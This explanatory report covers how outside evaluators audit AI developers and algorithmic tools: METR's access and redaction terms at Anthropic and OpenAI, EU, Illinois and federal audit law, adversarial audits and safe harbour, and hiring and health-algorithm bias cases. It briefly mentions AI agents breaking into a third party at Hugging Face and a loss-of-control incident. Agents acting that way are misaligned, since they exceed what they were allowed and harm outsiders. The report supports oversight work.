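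METR takes no payment for these assessments, but it accepts free use of the companies' models. It used about $400,000 worth in six days at OpenAI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all provided access and tokens, according to METR. METR's *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could afford to lose the free credits, but no donor can replace the access that the companies provide.

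An auditor who gets a fixed sum in advance, whatever the findings, has less reason to please the company than an unpaid one who badly wants to come back. The safest arrangement would be for someone other than the company to choose and pay the auditor. Anthropic aims to have a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding.

### Doubts about METR's independence

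On September 16, 2026, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check on the company. Amodei had named METR a few days earlier as an example of the evaluators he had in mind. Some parts of Gyges's argument are stronger than others.

Personal ties to AI companies can raise doubts about an auditor's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some lab staff. Gyges contrasts this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest.

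The second is indirect funding. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of non-profit work on AI, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR grew out of an organisation that Coefficient Giving had funded, and more recently received $10 million through a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving also funded. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but concedes that this can't be proved.

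METR is also small. It has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The assessment that ended in October took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, which is enough to study one question but far from enough to monitor a company.

Lastly, Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, whereas banks cannot take away the authority of their supervisors, with whom Amodei had compared embedded evaluators. Gyges ranks this objection last, but it seems the most serious.

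METR has embarrassed Anthropic more than once, which it would rarely do if it were simply an ally. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and badly framed questions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but said Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This record is evidence of honesty, but readers can't tell from it what METR left unexplored or phrased more gently. An accountant with the same social ties would have to step aside regardless of their record.

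METR has also faced the situation Bak-Coleman imagined, in which a company offers an evaluator a job. During the Anthropic assessment, one team member had been in talks with the company about a role, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had that person's work reviewed by a colleague without the conflict. Disclosure is better than silence, but the company and the evaluator could both sign a ban on job talks during an assessment and for some months afterwards, which would prevent the problem.

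### What the company may redact

Companies usually ask to see a report before publication so that they can remove secrets. Anthropic's Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised its assessors "editorial independence". Reuters, citing two people familiar with the discussions, reported that both companies privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, in talks that were still going on.

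On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment, desks, and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic says it can't veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories of sensitive information that it defined beforehand, and it decides whether a passage falls within them.

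The first assessment to test such promises came three weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the October one. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and the right to say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It used both to report that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

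The main finding remained. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can see part of the basis for this estimate. On Anthropic's version of a standard index of benchmark scores, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

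METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 percent. This is the more important number for judging whether AI is starting to speed up its own development, and it is much harder to check. Readers have little more than METR's word on key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, all of which are in METR's table of what it saw but could not describe.

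Redactions did much less damage at OpenAI, although the company had a similarly broad right to make them. OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so the team paraphrased others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets to distinguish them from quotations. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

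A company can also influence a report without deleting anything. After OpenAI commented on the draft, the investigators corrected errors and revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They stand by their conclusions, but say in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. This admission is unusually candid, and other evaluators who don't mention the pressure probably feel it too. Publishing the company's comments alongside the report, with the auditor's response to each, would let readers see what changed.

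### Publishing evidence or only conclusions

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, has made the fullest argument for publishing more than a conclusion. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is too early to talk about verifying companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague and nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. She thinks the field lacks concrete evidence, which outside investigators should produce, as scientists do, and publish as fully as they can.

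She expects three benefits:

1. Companies could learn from one another's safety work in enough detail to try it themselves. They can't easily share such details in private, for social and legal reasons, and what they publish now is often too general to be useful.
2. Scientists outside the companies could take part in setting standards. They stand to lose as much as anyone from a catastrophe and gain less from going fast, so they would probably weigh speed against safety differently.
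3. Readers could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can distinguish a rigorous investigation from a friendly one.

Under this approach, readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but would no longer have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Cotra accepts that the evidence will never be complete. Her own team described its methods in an appendix but published neither its code nor the prompts it gave its AI assistants.

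The companies have two main reasons for secrecy. Anthropic says some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Its solution is for evaluators to see everything and publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions". It gave a third reason for the November redactions, which was that the confidential information could speed up other AI developers. A company that worries about the pace of AI may sincerely want to avoid that, but it also has a commercial reason to, and an outsider can't tell which motive lay behind a particular deletion.

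The disagreement is sharpest over the first benefit on Cotra's list. She wants competitors to learn from the published evidence, which is what the companies fear. Whether an audit can satisfy both sides depends on its subject. The Hugging Face team was studying what agents did to one another and to a third party, and could describe most of that without explaining how OpenAI trains its models. METR was studying the speed of research at Anthropic, so the best evidence was a record of which research methods worked. Rivals might have learned what to try next if that record had been published.

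In cases like the second, another evaluator could examine the redacted evidence under the same confidentiality terms and say publicly whether it reached the same conclusion. This would partly provide the third benefit, a check on the first evaluator's judgement, but neither of the other two. The company would give up very little secrecy, so a refusal would suggest that it had some other reason to object.

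Secrecy can leave readers poorly informed even when nothing published is false. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same risk report, the central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was accurate, but only people who had seen the private version could know how close the estimate was to two.

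### Disagreements and endings

When METR and OpenAI disagreed about a redaction, they looked for wording that both could accept. If they had failed, METR could have said on the first page that OpenAI had removed something important. METR's agreement with Anthropic worked much the same way. This is a safeguard because a company has to weigh each deletion against an embarrassing notice. But the notice doesn't restore the deleted evidence, and the safeguard weakens each time a company decides to accept the notice, as Anthropic did in November.

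A stronger agreement would send disputes to a third party whom both sides accept, such as a retired judge or a technical expert. That person would read the disputed passage and decide within a week or two whether it belonged to an agreed category of secrets. A source told Reuters that what labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information relevant to a model's risk, so the agreement should specify whether secrecy or disclosure takes priority when that happens.

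The company can usually end a voluntary arrangement whenever it likes. Bot Mutiny reports that METR itself acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. A contract can't remove this risk, but it can discourage the company from ending the work abruptly. A fixed term with a notice period would help, as would a right for the auditor to publish its findings so far and a duty on both sides to announce that the work had stopped and why.

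### Two audits of hiring software

Companies that sell hiring tools faced these choices several years before the frontier labs. Two of them, pymetrics and HireVue, commissioned outside audits in 2020 and made them public in 2021.

Pymetrics had job applicants play short computer games and used the results to recommend candidates to employers. It paid a team from Northeastern University to examine its software. The team had access to the source code and set out to answer a narrow question, whether the software did what the company promised about discrimination. The promise referred to the four-fifths rule, a guideline that American regulators use to spot hiring practices that may discriminate:

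selection rate of the group with the lower rate ÷ selection rate of the group with the highest rate ≥ 0.8

If a tool recommends 50 percent of the men who apply, it should recommend at least 40 percent of the women. The auditors found that pymetrics did test its models against this rule, and they looked for ways the safeguard could fail. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues published the results in a peer-reviewed 2021 paper, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*.

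The terms had weaknesses. Several pymetrics employees co-wrote the paper, which makes it hard for a reader to separate the auditors' views from the company's. The narrow question also left out whether the games predicted job performance. The four-fifths rule doesn't measure this, since a tool that picked people at random would pass it.

HireVue sold software that scored recorded video interviews. It hired ORCAA, an auditing firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to examine one use of its products, ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. ORCAA asked people with a stake in the software what might go wrong and considered how HireVue dealt with their concerns. This is a legitimate method and can raise problems that a test of selection rates would miss.

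The trouble began when HireVue announced that, according to the audit, its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Readers had to go through a download form and accept conditions on use to get the report itself, and most people who saw the announcement never saw the audit's scope. Alex Engler, then at Brookings, argued in a 2021 article for Fast Company that the company had made the audit sound broader than it was.

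Both companies chose and paid their auditors, so neither audit was strictly independent. But anyone can read the pymetrics paper and see what question the auditors asked and that they left out job performance. HireVue's audit may have been just as honest, but the company controlled how the public learned of it. The Northeastern team's access to code mattered, and so did publishing the paper, because readers could check pymetrics's claims about the audit against it.

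### A checklist of terms

| Term | What to agree | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Published criteria; ideally someone other than the company chooses | The company picks from a private shortlist and gives no reasons |
| Payment | A fixed sum in advance, or independent funding; disclosure of free credits | Part of the fee depends on the findings or on renewal |
| Other ties | Disclosure of business deals, shared funders and close relationships; no job talks during the audit | The auditor also sells the company's products |
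| Questions | A written list of what is in and out of scope, which the auditor may publish | The company announces a result wider than the list |
| Changes of scope | Both sides must consent, and the report records every change | A planned check disappears without explanation |
| Time | Enough for a second round of data, with a right to extend | The work must end before a release date that the company won't move |
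| Records | The auditor selects samples and gets a second source to test them against | Only the company knows how it chose the files |
| Interviews | The auditor chooses the people and sees them alone; the company promises not to retaliate | A company observer sits in on every conversation |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, with a right to disclose each use and its effect on the findings | The company may remove anything non-public and forbid any mention of it |
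| Comments on drafts | The company may correct facts; the auditor publishes its comments | Requests about tone and emphasis that readers never see |
| Disputes | A named outsider decides by a deadline | The company has the last word |
| Publicity | The full report is free to read; the auditor may correct the company's account | A press release appears and the report is behind a form |
| Repairs | A dated return visit to test the fixes | The company reports its own fixes and nobody checks |
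| Ending | A notice period, a right to publish findings so far, and a public statement of reasons | The company can cancel access at once and in silence |

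## Legal rights to access, and audits without permission

A company that doesn't want an audit can decline to sign any of these terms. The auditor can look for a law that overrides the refusal, or work from outside with material the company can't withhold. The laws differ most in whom they empower. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers the right to request data, and its AI Act lets regulators evaluate models. Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor, but it doesn't give outsiders either of these powers.

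### Data for researchers under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* counts 28 such services since August 31, 2026, when the European Commission added three. One of the three, ChatGPT, is the first generative AI service on the list and has until January 2027 to comply, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. According to a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller, reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), ChatGPT counts as a search engine because it now has search functions and the DSA has no category for large AI services. Hiring tools, welfare models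 and less popular chatbots fall outside these duties.

Before the DSA, researchers depended on what platforms chose to offer. Boutopoulou (2026) recalls in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that Twitter, now X, ended free research access in 2023 and that Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle a year later. Article 40 of the DSA gave researchers two legal routes to access, which the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency explains in its *FAQs* (2025).

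The first route covers data that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts. Researchers apply directly to the company, and those at non-profit organisations qualify too. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and ask only for what they need to study "systemic risks", which include illegal content, discrimination and harm to elections or minors.

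The second route covers non-public data. Applicants must also belong to a research organisation, promise to publish their results free of charge, and get approval from a national regulator. A journalist or a group of affected users would need a university or similar body to take up their question.

Companies have handled the first route very differently. Bruns reports that X has rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok has approved about three quarters. In October 2025 the Commission reached preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta, and in December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the principles behind the decision against X are that a platform may not set a price that restricts research, turn people away because of their affiliation or location,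 or use its terms of use to ban qualified researchers from scraping.

### One request for TikTok's data

By mid-September 2026, regulators had not approved any application for non-public data, according to Bruns. They had received 49 applications by May 19, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). One of the first teams to apply described its attempt in DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). The first four steps below include that team's experience, and the last three would have followed an approval.

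1. The researchers check whether public data would answer their question. The Irish media regulator requires this in Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.
2. They work out which data to request. Platforms have to publish catalogues of what they hold, but Bruns calls the catalogues superficial so far. Researchers may ask for data that a catalogue leaves out, if they can guess that it exists. An example is the results of A/B tests, in which a platform shows different versions of a feature to different users.
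3. They apply through an online portal. This team filed its request with the Dutch regulator on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened. Since TikTok is based in Ireland, the decision belonged to the Irish regulator.
4. The regulator has 80 working days to decide. The Irish regulator took about that long and refused on February 19, 2026, because the application failed five of seven criteria. Among other things, the team had not shown enough about its independence from commercial interests or its data security.
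5. After an approval, the regulator sends the platform a "reasoned request" that specifies the data and how the researchers will get it. The platform may have to transfer files, or let the researchers work in a secure environment that the data never leaves.
6. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that access would endanger security or confidential information. Commercial interests can justify a more secure form of access but not an automatic refusal. The platform can also propose mediation, which doesn't bind the regulator. If it thinks the researchers are entitled to nothing, it may have to appeal under Irish broadcasting law, as the law firm Matheson explains in Mondaq's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.
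7. The researchers receive the data with documentation, analyse it with tools of their own choice, and publish. The regulator monitors them and can withdraw access at any time.

Two members of the team had already taken part in a European Research Council pilot of the procedure, so inexperience probably doesn't explain the refusal. The DSA substantially limits a platform's ability to block a request, but so far requests haven't reached the platforms. A team that wants to compare several platforms also has to file a separate application for each.

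Even after a request is approved, there may be a dispute over what counts as data. Annabell (*Regulating a floating signifier*, 2026) points out that the DSA never defines the word and platforms take it to mean aggregated, anonymised, predefined datasets. That reading would exclude most of what an auditor needs to study a design choice, such as a memo on why engineers changed a ranking formula. Another paragraph of Article 40 requires platforms to explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms, but only to regulators.

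### Regulators' powers under the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office normally starts evaluating a general-purpose model by asking the developer for documents. If those aren't enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including access to source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2, 2026.

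An outside researcher can't start such an evaluation, but one with worrying results could try to persuade the Act's panel of independent scientists to issue a "qualified alert", which can prompt the office to investigate. The Act gives national authorities access to documentation and training data for high-risk systems, a category that includes many hiring and welfare tools. They can get source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient.

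Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories agree to have independent outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. A company can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The company first decides for itself whether an exception applies, but the AI Office can challenge that decision.

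### The yearly audit in Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the law, SB 315, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From January 1, 2028, each must hire an auditor every year.

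The law sets some terms that are negotiated in voluntary audits. The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, and it can require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid copying and note-taking.

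The audit is also narrow in scope. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which largely means writing a safety framework, publishing it and following it. The law lists the topics a framework must cover, but the company sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so a company with lax thresholds could follow them and pass the audit.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a Senate text from May, requires the company to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The company may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but has to describe and justify each redaction. METR negotiated a stronger safeguard at Anthropic, the right to say for itself whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

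The state has few ways to check the redactions. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report, though the company must keep a copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. People who think an audit was a sham can't sue (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*).

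### The proposed FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would go further. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with co-sponsors including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action since the bill was referred to two House committees that day. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would sort developers into tiers by their revenue and AI spending over three years. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois, except that the auditor would also have a right of access to staff and systems as well as records.

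Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by a new official in the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough, as well as whether the company followed its own rules. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to measure either, so the verdict would depend heavily on the method each verifier proposes when it applies for a licence.

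The verifier's terms are better than any that evaluators have obtained by agreement. A company's security rules for verifiers would have to be "narrowly tailored", and the verifier would record every material limit on its access. It would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so the company couldn't soften the report before the government saw it. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had flagged the weakness and the company had failed to fix it. The company would still pick its verifier, but this risk would give the verifier a reason not to be lenient.

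The federal bill would also widen the duty to report incidents. Goyal and colleagues observe that the break-in at Hugging Face didn't trigger mandatory reporting in California, where the law covers only narrowly defined incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk. The Illinois text counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The federal bill has no such condition, so a similar break-in would arguably have to be reported.

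In exchange, states would lose the power to set their own audit rules for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. If the bill passed in this form, it could displace the Illinois audit requirement before the first audit took place.

### How New York City's audit law failed

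New York City's Local Law 144 has the longest track record of any AI audit mandate, but that record consists mostly of missing audits. Since July 2023, employers that screen job applicants with automated tools have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race and ethnicity, using the same ratio as pymetrics's auditors. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very poor result and keep using the tool.

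In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the audit reports and notices, as a job seeker would, and record how easy they were to find. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, less than 5 percent, and notices from 13.

These counts don't show how many employers broke the law. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if its score is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or can overrule a human's conclusion. Employers decide whether their own tool meets this definition, and they don't have to publish that decision. An employer with no report might be breaking the law, might use no such tool, or might have decided that a recruiter's judgement counts for slightly more than the score. Outsiders can't distinguish between these cases, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

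Nearly all the published audits met the four-fifths rule, but they can't be used to judge how fair hiring tools in the city are. The audited tools may have been that fair, but an employer with a poor ratio also had good reason to decide that the law didn't apply to it. Publishing the ratio could invite a discrimination lawsuit, while the fines for not publishing started at $500.

Enforcement did little to correct this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. When the auditors called the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, three quarters of the calls never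 reached the right department. Applicants are also unlikely to complain about software they don't know an employer used.

The discretion the law left to employers did as much damage as its narrow scope, which the Center for Democracy and Technology blames. Illinois avoided part of this problem by basing coverage on computing power and revenue, which are harder to reinterpret than how much weight a recruiter gives a score. A public register of employers that use these tools, including those that claim an exemption, would have let the city and outside researchers see whom to check.

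### Records requests and court cases

Freedom-of-information laws let anyone ask a public body for documents, and reporters used them to obtain Rotterdam's model. Requests under these laws can also provide the data for an audit of a private product. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica used a records request to get the risk scores that software called COMPAS had given more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. It compared the scores with later arrest records and found that the software had mistakenly predicted reoffending almost twice as often for Black defendants as for white defendants. The vendor disputed the analysis and never disclosed how it calculated the scores.

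These laws rarely apply directly to private companies, and agencies can withhold trade secrets and personal data. Legislators can also exempt documents in advance. The Illinois amendment exempts auditors' working papers and unredacted audit reports from records requests if the state ever obtains them.

A lawsuit can reveal more, because a judge can order either side to hand over evidence. Idaho used a formula to cut the care budgets of people with developmental disabilities and refused to reveal it, calling it a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union sued and obtained the formula. Its experts learned that the state had thrown out about two thirds of its historical records because of errors and built the formula on what remained. Nobody could have worked that out from the budgets alone. In 2016 the judge held that the scheme violated the recipients' right to due process.

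Court disclosure takes years, and someone with a legal claim has to bring the case. The results may also stay secret, because judges often limit sensitive material to the lawyers and their experts, who can't publish it, and a settlement can end the case before anyone discusses the evidence in open court. Even supervised access may not be enough. When Houston's teachers sued over software that rated their performance, their expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could but still couldn't reproduce the scores.

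### Test accounts, scraping and donated data

In an adversarial audit, the auditor works without the company's consent or help. Most such audits of online services use one of three methods.

An auditor using test accounts invents users who differ in one respect, such as age, and compares what the service shows them. This is the software version of the paired housing tests, and it gives good evidence of cause because the auditor keeps everything else about the users the same. But invented users have little account history and behave oddly, so the service may treat them differently from real people.

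Scraping means using a program to collect pages a service displays. It can cover millions of posts or job advertisements, but only those the program can reach, and it can't show which ones a particular person saw.

Users can donate data to auditors by installing a browser extension that records what a service shows them, or by downloading their own data and passing it on. European privacy law helps by giving people a right to a copy of their personal data. In 2025 the EU's top court held that people subject to an automated decision can also demand an explanation of the procedure and principles behind it. A company that objects on grounds of trade secrecy has to show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. The main problem with donated data is that volunteers may differ from other users. People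 who install a researcher's extension may be younger, more technical or more suspicious of the company, and the auditor needs to know enough about them to correct for these differences.

These methods work best together. If donated feeds suggest that older users see fewer job advertisements, test accounts can check whether age is the cause, and scraping can show how many advertisements were available. Companies also find it harder to prepare for uninvited audits than for invited ones, because they don't know the tests are coming.

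### Legal risks and safe harbour

Companies have often responded to such audits with threats. In 2021, after pressure from Facebook, AlgorithmWatch shut down an Instagram study that relied on about 1,500 volunteers with a browser extension. The same summer, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose extension collected political advertisements. Facebook said a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission required it to do so, but the commission publicly contradicted this.

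United States law has become somewhat more favorable to auditors. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that researchers who planned to test job sites with fake accounts wouldn't violate the main anti-hacking law just by breaking the sites' terms. In 2022 an appeals court took a similar view of scraping public profiles from LinkedIn. But LinkedIn then won its breach-of-contract case against the scraper, a company called hiQ. An auditor who breaks the terms of use is therefore unlikely to go to prison but could still lose a lawsuit, or run out of money defending one. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over research that included scraping, and the case went on for eight months before a judge dismissed it in 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its criticism.

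Auditors of AI models also risk having their accounts closed. To test whether a chatbot will help with a crime, they have to ask it for that help, and the company's automated systems may flag the request as a real attempt.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies make two promises to researchers. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow the usual rules on reporting flaws and protecting privacy. Under the technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for such work. Each promise is of limited use without the other, since a researcher who is protected from lawsuits still can't test a model from a suspended account. Hundreds of researchers signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

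One objection is that anyone caught misusing a model could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting trusted outside bodies, such as universities, vet researchers in advance, and giving suspended users a fair appeal. Vetting by the company itself would be simpler but would let it exclude its critics. Researchers who prefer to stay anonymous would also be hard to protect, though anonymity is sometimes the only way to see how the company treats an ordinary user.

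By 2026 companies had adopted only parts of the idea. Those that signed the EU's code of practice promised not to retaliate, in court or by technical means, against independent evaluators they give access to after a model's release, provided the evaluators follow certain rules. This is close to what Longpre and colleagues asked for, but it protects only people the company has already let in. Several developers also protect participants in their bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. OpenAI's 2025 bounty for getting around its biological safeguards accepted only vetted applicants who signed a confidentiality agreement, so it did not help auditors who wanted to publish. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs such programmes for other companies, released a standard safe-harbour text for AI research, but each company decides whether to adopt it.

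None of these promises clearly covers a journalist who opens fifty accounts to check whether a chatbot gives women worse salary advice. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office rejected a request to exempt AI safety research from the ban on breaking digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' problems came mainly from companies' terms and account bans, which copyright law doesn't control. The DSA currently gives the strongest protection, because the Commission can fine a platform that obstructs qualified researchers, but it protects only work on public data from the largest services.

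### Design choices that stay hidden

Suppose an auditor sends a hiring tool 2,000 pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's age, and finds that it ranks the older applicant lower in most pairs. This finding is strong and may be enough for a lawsuit. But the auditor can't tell why the tool does this, and each possible cause would need a different repair. The developer may have trained the tool on data from a firm that had mostly hired young people, told it to predict who would stay ten years, or included a variable that reveals age, such as graduation year.

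An outside test also can't reveal which alternatives the developer rejected, whether its staff had already measured the gap, or who decided to release the tool anyway. If applicants learn whether they got an interview, outsiders may be able to work out the employer's cut-off, but not why it was set there. For a chatbot, the hidden choices include what the developer removed from the training data and what it told the human raters to reward.

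Records requests and lawsuits can reveal such decisions, as in Idaho, but only if someone wrote them down and kept the document. The Illinois audit will cover a company's internal controls and may uncover some of these decisions, but the public will see only the unredacted parts.

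## Examining the design choices

An auditor with inside access can narrow down the causes of a biased or unsafe result by looking at the decisions people made and asking what would have happened if they had decided otherwise.

The work has five steps:

1. List the decisions. For a scoring tool these are usually its purpose, the outcome it predicts (the target), the data it learns from, the variables it uses (the features), what its training optimises (the objective), the cut-off for acting on a score, people's power to override it, and limits on its use.
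2. Find out who made each decision, when and why. A document from the time is better evidence than an explanation given later.
3. Identify the alternatives. The developers may have considered some and rejected them. Others come from similar systems or from the people the system affects.
4. Rerun the system with one alternative at a time and keep everything else the same. This takes code and data as well as documents.
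5. Report who gains and who loses under each alternative, and what happens to accuracy.

The table below lists these decisions for Rotterdam's welfare model, with an alternative an auditor could consider for each. The details of the model come from Lighthouse Reports and from Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an article Lighthouse Reports produced with WIRED.

| Decision | What Rotterdam chose | A possible alternative |
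|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Choose whom to investigate for breaking welfare rules | Find payments that are too high or too low, and help people correct them |
| Target | Any breach, deliberate or accidental | Deliberate fraud only |
| Data | 12,707 people the city had investigated after random selection, tips or checks on a particular group | Only the people it had selected at random |
| Features | 315 variables, including 54 based on caseworkers' subjective assessments | Leave out the subjective assessments |
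| Objective | Tell past rule-breakers from everyone else | The same, with a limit on gaps between groups |
| Cut-off | The top tenth of scores | A smaller share, or a minimum probability of fraud |
| Override | Officials consider the score when they decide whom to investigate | An official must first record separate grounds for suspicion |
| Limits on use | Yearly retraining, in use from 2017 to 2021 | Suspend the model whenever it fails a bias test |

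### A health tool that predicted cost

American hospitals and insurers use commercial software to pick out patients for extra care, such as help from a dedicated team of nurses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used of these programs at a large academic hospital, comparing its scores for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the extra care if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

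The software didn't use race. But among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

An ordinary accuracy check would have missed this. The software predicted medical costs for the following year about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The problem was using cost as the target. Among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, probably because of barriers such as poverty, distance from care and distrust of doctors. An accurate forecast of their costs therefore understated how ill they were.

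The researchers then changed the target. They trained three new models in the same way on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table gives the results for patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
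| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the group selected. If the number of places is fixed, the patients who lose places are mostly white people with high expected bills and fewer active illnesses. A hospital that mainly wants to control spending would also be worse off, because the new group accounts for less of that spending.

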